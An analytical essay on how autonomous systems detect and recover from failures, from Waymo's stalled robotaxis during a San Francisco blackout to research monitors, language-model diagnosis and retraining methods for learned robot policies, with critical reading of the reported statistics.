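Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and the assistants took longer to answer, so some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

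A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. If all of them had been there at once and each had sent a question every ten minutes, they would have sent 83 a minute. At one minute per answer, 70 assistants could have answered only 70 a minute, even if no car in any other city had needed help.

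The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) had emphasised that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that first responders had to move, and the company declines to speculate about the responders' experience. KQED and SFCTA both write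 of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have confused stops with cars, since the 829 cars averaged almost two stops each.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The cars recognised the dark traffic lights, and it was reasonable for any one of them to ask for confirmation, but the design had not allowed for hundreds asking at once. Software was still part of the problem, since the cars' rule for when to ask created the backlog, and Waymo later changed the software.

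The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars can account for dark lights there and send fewer questions. An alert also warns staff when questions about dark lights suddenly increase. A fleet can detect a blackout much more reliably than a single car can, because one dark light may just be broken. If a company normally receives ten questions an hour about dark lights, the probability of receiving 30 in one hour by chance is less than one in a million.

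Companies may also need more staff, particularly to answer the phone. A Californian law gave them until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. After the blackout, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, raised the possibility of a power cut that also brings down the mobile network, in which case no number of assistants would help. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time, but the car then has to find a safe place to stop on its own.

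Each of these fixes covers only part of the problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they had no scripted response for. In November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A blackout marker could not have helped with flooding. An alert that counted every kind of question might have given an early warning, but the one in Waymo's filing counts only questions about traffic lights.

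## Monitoring and recovery for learned robot policies, 2023 to 2026

A Waymo car requests help when its software detects uncertainty, but robot arms increasingly run on software that gives no such signal. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the block in the drawer", into robot motions. It learns mostly from recordings of successful work, and it outputs a short sequence of movements with no statement of what they should achieve.

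Earlier monitors relied on explicit predictions of what should happen. Livingstone predicted what the sensors should show after each command, and a planning robot could compare an action's result with the effects listed in its action model. A learned policy provides no such prediction. The arm may carry a cup to the wrong shelf even though the motors follow every command exactly and the movement looks as smooth as a correct one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot can appear competent at each step while an early mistake, such as a misread instruction, has no visible effect until much later.

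In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that could usually put a block in a drawer and close it. When the drawer faced a different way from the training recordings, every attempt to close it failed. They suggest that the policy had learned movements for one orientation rather than how drawers work. A drop in speed reveals a dead motor in a walking robot, but software needs more than a speed measurement to tell whether a drawer is properly shut.

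### When a policy disagrees with itself

Inconsistency between a policy's successive plans can warn of failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that checks for this inconsistency in diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement. Such a policy may pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next without anything being wrong, but if it wavers between left and right during a single run, it may be failing.

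The policy plans h actions, carries out the first k and then plans again. If h is 16 and k is 8, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel draws many samples of each plan and measures the distance D between the two sets of overlapping actions. Its score after j new plans is

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j.

The distances add up, so slight jitter eventually triggers an alarm if it persists. In simulation, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of 50 successful runs stayed below it.

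One test of the check on overlapping plans used two simulated robots that had to close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but monitors that compared the camera images with familiar ones raised an alarm in every one of these runs. Over familiar and unfamiliar boxes together, the check on overlapping plans classified 96% of runs correctly. The check is useful because novelty detection can raise an alarm even when a robot copes well with something it has never seen.

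The check is much weaker when a policy is consistently wrong. In tests dominated by such failures, it detected only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and gave it a video of the run, a description of the task and the time remaining. The combination detected 93% of the failures but raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The video mattered because the model (GPT-4o) classified every run in the box-closing test as a failure when given only a single image. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

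On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Its alarm threshold was based on only ten earlier successful runs. Even if the threshold had been the highest of those ten scores, the next successful run would have had a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, so ten runs can't support a false-alarm limit of 5%.

### Learning what progress looks like

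Another kind of monitor tracks the task rather than the policy. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan et al., 2026) trains a network to estimate, from recent camera images and the instruction, which phase of the task the robot is in, whether it is failing and whether it has finished. The monitor does not use the policy's plans or the robot's commands, so it can work with any controller.

Examples of failure are hard to find because robot recordings mostly show successful work, and labelling failures frame by frame is expensive. The researchers first trained the network on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from 12 tasks. It had to predict features of future images from the current images and the robot's commands, and infer the commands from how the scene changed. They then trained it on a small set of runs labelled with phases, failures and completions. This second stage also penalised the network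 for switching back and forth between phases, since a robot that misidentifies its phase as "pick" while placing an object may repeat the wrong action.

In the main physical test, one robot arm picked up each reel and handed it to a second arm, which packed it into a tote. When the monitor detected a failure, separate software started a recovery that the researchers had prepared.

| Result | Real reel packing | Simulated tool sorting |
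|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 15 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Trials completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |

This is a strong result for a monitor that uses only camera images, and the monitor updates about five times a second. However, five of the 18 real failures remained unresolved, and five trials were not completed. If the robot handled one reel a minute with the same completion rate, a person would have to deal with seven or eight reels an hour. There were no false triggers in 40 trials, but the underlying rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials.

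A harder test on recorded runs showed that phases are easier to recognise than failures. After training on 52 labelled runs, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time, but its average precision for failures was only 45.9%. Average precision reaches 100% only if the monitor scores every failing moment as more suspicious than every normal one. With 100 labelled runs, average precision rose to 72.0%, while phase accuracy barely changed. The monitor had already been trained on plenty of normal picking and placing, so the extra examples helped mainly with failures.

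### Asking a language model what went wrong

After detecting a failure, a robot still has to decide what to do next. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used a language model to explain failures after they had happened. It first turned the robot's images, sounds and joint readings into a written log of objects, their positions and events. The language model then checked each subgoal in turn. If a subgoal had failed, the model searched the log for the cause. For example, it might find that the robot had failed to put a pot on a burner because the pot had fallen earlier. If every subgoal had succeeded but the task had failed, the model looked for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner.

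In simulated cases where an action had gone wrong, the language model's correction plans succeeded 79.1% of the time when it had an explanation of the failure and 41.9% when it did not. But the simulator supplied perfect information about which objects were present and what state they were in. The written log also described positions with only eight relations, such as "inside", "near" and "below". It could record that a cup was below a sofa, if the camera had seen it there, but not that a table was wobbling.

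In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a step had failed and explain why. They created about 49,000 examples by spoiling successful simulated runs in seven ways, such as loosening the grip, shifting the gripper sideways or swapping two steps. The model also performed well on real robots and unfamiliar tasks, and its feedback helped other programs complete more tasks. However, all seven types of training failure were mistakes by the robot, and none involved a change in the world, such as somebody locking a drawer.

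### DiMuRe's diagnosis and repairs

*DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) connects diagnosis to several kinds of repair. Its robots follow task programs that combine vision, motion and their own retries, built in advance by another system, Encore. DiMuRe monitors each program as it runs and adds help when something disturbs it.

Its diagnosis uses hand-written rules that depend on the phase of the task: grasping, transporting, placing or verifying. To check a grasp, it first measures how far the gripper is open, since a fully closed gripper is probably empty. It then calculates

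e = ‖(movement of the object) − (movement of the gripper)‖.

The difference e between the gripper's movement and the object's is a residual, like the difference between encoder and gyroscope readings. If the gripper has moved 10 cm and the object only 2 cm in the same direction, e is 8 cm. The limit is 3.5 cm, so DiMuRe would not accept this as a grasp. The check can miss a failed grasp when the gripper moves only a short distance, because if it moves 3 cm and leaves the object behind, e is only 3 cm. DiMuRe therefore also checks for evidence that nothing else is supporting the object. If its view is not good enough to tell, it treats the answer as unknown and observes the scene again.

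To restore a lost grasp, it tries three methods in a fixed order:

1. It reuses the program's recorded grasp. If the object has moved 8 cm to the right, the robot shifts every point of the recorded path by 8 cm.
2. It plans a new grasp from the object's measured shape.
3. It calls a VLA policy trained for grasping, with a limit on how long the policy may run.

DiMuRe checks each method's preconditions before trying it and checks the grasp afterwards. If the original program ends without completing the task, a multimodal language model can write new code from images, the program's history and the results of earlier attempts. It runs the code, checks the outcome and revises the code, for up to 32 rounds. The system without this code-writing stage is called "local".

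They tested it in simulation with 30 task programs and nine kinds of disturbance, such as moving an object, tipping it over, making it slip from the gripper or shifting the place where it should go. The table covers 801 cases.

| Version | Tasks completed | Mean time per case | Movement steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 58.68% | 4.65 s | 1,000 |
| Program reuse only | 73.66% | 5.24 s | 1,000 |
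| Prepared skills only | 65.54% | 5.91 s | 1,000 |
| Local, with both | 77.65% | 5.47 s | 1,000 |
| Full, with replanning | 81.90% | 19.59 s | 1,400 |

Program reuse and the prepared skills helped with different problems. After an object slipped from the gripper, program reuse alone completed 72 of 90 cases and prepared skills alone completed 49. When an object had been turned, prepared skills completed 47 of 81 cases. Program reuse completed 26, no more than the original program, because a shifted copy of the old movement does not work if the handle now points the other way.

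The full version's extra 4.24 percentage points are harder to interpret. It had 400 more steps than the local version and could interrupt the original program early, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The local version's gain of almost 19 points comes from a fairer comparison, because it had the same step allowance as its baseline.

Even that figure depends on which cases are counted. The 801 cases leave out 90 in which the destination moved by only 6 cm. The original program completed 79 of these, the local version 67 and the full version 69. Perhaps the original movement was still close enough and trying to correct it made things worse. Including these cases reduces the local version's lead to 15.7 points. Yi and colleagues report both sets of results and say they chose the smaller set during earlier development. In about a fifth of the 801 cases, the planned disturbance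 never happened because its trigger conditions were not met.

A policy that keeps processing new images may also recover on its own. In a separate test, the VLA policy π0.5 completed 39 of 40 undisturbed tasks and 36 of 40 when the simulator was set to move the destination, although the destination moved in only 22 of those runs. The policy ran without DiMuRe and the disturbance rules differed, so these figures cannot show whether a VLA policy is more robust than a task program.

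### What the recovery times and diagnoses show

Local recovery took 1.80 seconds on average, compared with 62.86 seconds for replanning by the language model. The averages don't compare the two methods on the same problems, because 271 runs entered local recovery and 180 went on to replanning, often after the original program and local recovery had left a problem unsolved. Spread over all 801 cases, replanning accounts for almost the whole increase in mean time from 5.47 to 19.59 seconds. A delay of a minute could be acceptable when a robot has dropped a spoon and nobody is waiting, but not when it is holding something heavy over a person.

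Yi and colleagues also checked whether the system had identified the fault correctly. They could independently establish the fault and its timing in only 161 runs. The local version responded to 126 of these faults, by raising an alarm or adjusting its movement, and then completed the task in 94 of those runs (74.60%). It diagnosed the fault correctly in 57 runs and completed the task in 54 of them (94.74%).

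| Fault | Completed after any response (local version) | Completed after a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot never gripped the object | 23 of 31 | 15 of 15 |
| Robot lost its grip | 15 of 30 | 11 of 12 |
| Destination moved | 28 of 31 | 28 of 30 |
| Target object changed position or state | 28 of 34 | No correct diagnoses |
| All | 94 of 126 | 54 of 57 |

The success rate is 20 percentage points higher when the diagnosis is correct, but the diagnosis may not be the cause, because the two groups contain different kinds of runs. More than half of the correct diagnoses concern a moved destination, which the robot usually handled well anyway, while faults affecting the target object appear only in the middle column.

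A correct diagnosis goes with more success within both kinds of gripping fault, so the mix of faults does not fully explain the difference. The rest could come from easier cases. If an object is in plain view, the program is more likely both to identify the fault and to grasp the object on the next attempt. The right-hand column also includes runs with no recovery, and the diagnosis could not have caused their success.

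In at least 40 of the 94 successes, the robot responded without a correct diagnosis. If a robot sees that a cup has moved and adjusts its reach, it can succeed without recording that the cup moved. Measuring the benefit of diagnosis would require testing a system with and without diagnosis on the same faults.

### Retraining on real failures

F4R comes closer to that experiment, although its diagnosis guides retraining instead of immediate recovery. Yu and colleagues' system works in a cycle:

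1. A vision-language model reviews video of a failed run and identifies the earliest mistake and its likely cause.
2. The robot scans the objects with its wrist camera, and software rebuilds the scene in a simulator.
3. The software varies the conditions that the diagnosis blames, such as the drawer's orientation, and leaves the others fixed.
4. The policy trains on successful simulated runs and the original real recordings, then practises by reinforcement learning in the simulator.
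5. The robot returns to work, and any new failures start the next cycle.

A person has to film the workspace once with a phone, but the rest is automatic. The tests covered four tabletop tasks, with 20 real trials of each in ordinary conditions and 20 in conditions that had caused failures.

| Training | Ordinary conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
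| One hour of new human demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| F4R without diagnosis | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% |

Without diagnosis, the software varied conditions broadly instead of concentrating on those that had caused trouble, and successes under failure conditions fell from 72 to 62 out of 80. This is reasonably good evidence that diagnosis makes retraining more effective, though broad variation already provided most of the improvement. On the bowl-stacking task, three cycles raised success from 30% to 80%, then 90% and 95%.

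The diagnosis matched human labels in 69 of 80 runs at the first attempt and in 74 within two attempts. The six remaining errors involved a shifted camera or a change in lighting. Both problems might arise over a long deployment, as screws loosen and the days get shorter. They are hard to spot in one video because the model has to compare the scene with how it used to look.

Rebuilding a scene took about half an hour, plus 5 to 10 minutes to prepare the objects, and the policy then had to be trained. F4R can improve a robot's later performance, but the robot needs another method to handle failures in the meantime.

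### Where mobile manipulation breaks down

A robot that tidies a kitchen has to combine many skills, and each skill's success depends on the state in which the previous action left the robot. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested a VLA policy that completed 80% of simulated single-skill tasks. When a planner combined these skills into household tasks with 2 to 15 steps, the success rate was 19%.

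Simple arithmetic could explain much of this drop. If each step succeeds independently 80% of the time and there are no retries, a seven-step task succeeds 21% of the time. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers identified the earliest error that the robot had not corrected in each of the 81 failures. Three runs of a coding agent suggested causes, which people then checked against the video and simulator records.

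- Planning errors accounted for 21.0% of the failures. The robot chose the wrong object, for example, or lost track of what it had already done.
- Navigation and base positioning accounted for 25.9%. The robot often reached the right part of the room but stopped where its arm could not do the job.
- Handling errors accounted for 53.1%, including missed grasps and badly placed objects.

The researchers left the policy unchanged and added help for each problem. The planner received step-by-step guides from demonstration videos and could search earlier camera images. Before using its arm, the robot checked its distance from the target and moved its base if necessary. It could also correct the gripper's position just before a grasp. The success rate rose to 47%, and to 49% in scenes not used during development. On a real robot, it rose from 5 of 20 trials to 13 of 20.

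Moving the base produced the largest single gain, from 29% to 40%. The distance check is in effect a precondition, like the reaching limit in the NAO robot's action model, added outside the policy because the policy itself lacked one. The researchers took the check's thresholds from successful training runs, but they still had to realise that distance mattered.

As planning and positioning improved, more runs got far enough for the robot to drop something. Fixing one cause of failure therefore changes how often the others appear, so a failure record can go out of date as soon as engineers act on it. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a single policy without the added structure, reached a similar level of success, completing 44% of the development tasks and 45% of the others.

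### Can general knowledge fill the gaps?

Language models are trained on text that covers many of the things hand-written models leave out. Chen, Aijaz and Deng (2026), in *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery*, describe a trade-off between preparation and speed. A planner with explicit rules can quickly compare the expected state with the actual one, but somebody has to model every action needed for recovery. A language model needs less preparation but takes longer to answer. They cite 15.4 seconds for planning with GPT-4 and 2.9 seconds for a small model trained for the purpose.

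In the most direct test, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026, *SPINE*) disabled two kinds of remotely operated two-armed robot by planting hardware and software faults. Their system, SPINE, used language-model agents to inspect the software, make repairs and tell a novice what to check by hand. It resolved every fault. Human operators with the coding assistant Claude Code but without SPINE resolved 76% of the faults on one robot and 99% on the other.

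Before the researchers planted any faults, SPINE compiled a profile of the working robot, with its normal settings, tests and instructions for checking each part. Without the profile, it resolved 79% of the faults on the first robot, and without the hardware instructions, 57%. Without the hardware instructions, it still fixed all the faults that were purely in software, but after 45 minutes it had not dealt with a pressed emergency-stop button, a fault that every human operator resolved. The percentages are rough because there was only one trial of each scenario without these aids. The pattern makes sense, though, because an agent can read code and error messages directly but can learn about a button only if it thinks to ask.

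Results from the other systems support the same conclusion. In the RoboMonitor tests, Google's general robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2, given a few examples, had an average precision of 32.5% for failures, compared with 72.0% for the monitor trained on 100 labelled runs. In the mobile-manipulation study, the success rate was 47% with guides from demonstrations in the same simulated kitchens and 40% with guides from other robots in real homes, although that difference could be due to chance.

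General knowledge therefore seems useful for suggesting possible causes and repairs, but it is a poor substitute for facts about a particular robot. Stronger models may narrow the gap by generating better questions, but checking whether the button had been pressed would still require a camera image, a measurement or a person's answer.

These experiments provide less evidence about causes that nobody foresaw. Ham and colleagues chose which faults to plant, Yi and colleagues chose their nine disturbances, and the failures used to test REFLECT in simulation were also planted. Success on such faults shows that a language model can replace some hand-written rules, but not how often it would identify a cause that the researchers hadn't listed. F4R and the mobile-manipulation study used failures that arose by themselves, but in tabletop and household tasks that researchers had set up.

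### Evidence from longer runs

A month of unattended work would test these monitors in ways that short trials do not. RoboMonitor's physical test had 40 trials and Sentinel's had 20 runs, while DiMuRe's results with disturbances all come from simulation. SPINE's final check normally monitors the robot for ten seconds, and Ham and colleagues say that passing it does not establish long-term reliability. In a survey covering work up to April 2026, Kim and colleagues say that methods that intervene when a robot is uncertain are immature.

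Longer commercial runs, such as AGIBOT's factory livestream, don't show how well monitoring works, because a high success rate could also come from a task that rarely goes wrong.

Monitors with a fixed definition of normal behaviour are particularly vulnerable to changes over time. Sentinel's limit on false alarms applies only while new runs resemble those used to set its threshold. If the gripper's pads wear smooth or the camera slowly tilts, successful runs may begin to trigger alarms. Engineers could stop these false alarms by resetting the threshold using recent successful runs, but the monitor might then classify the wear as normal until the gripper started dropping things.
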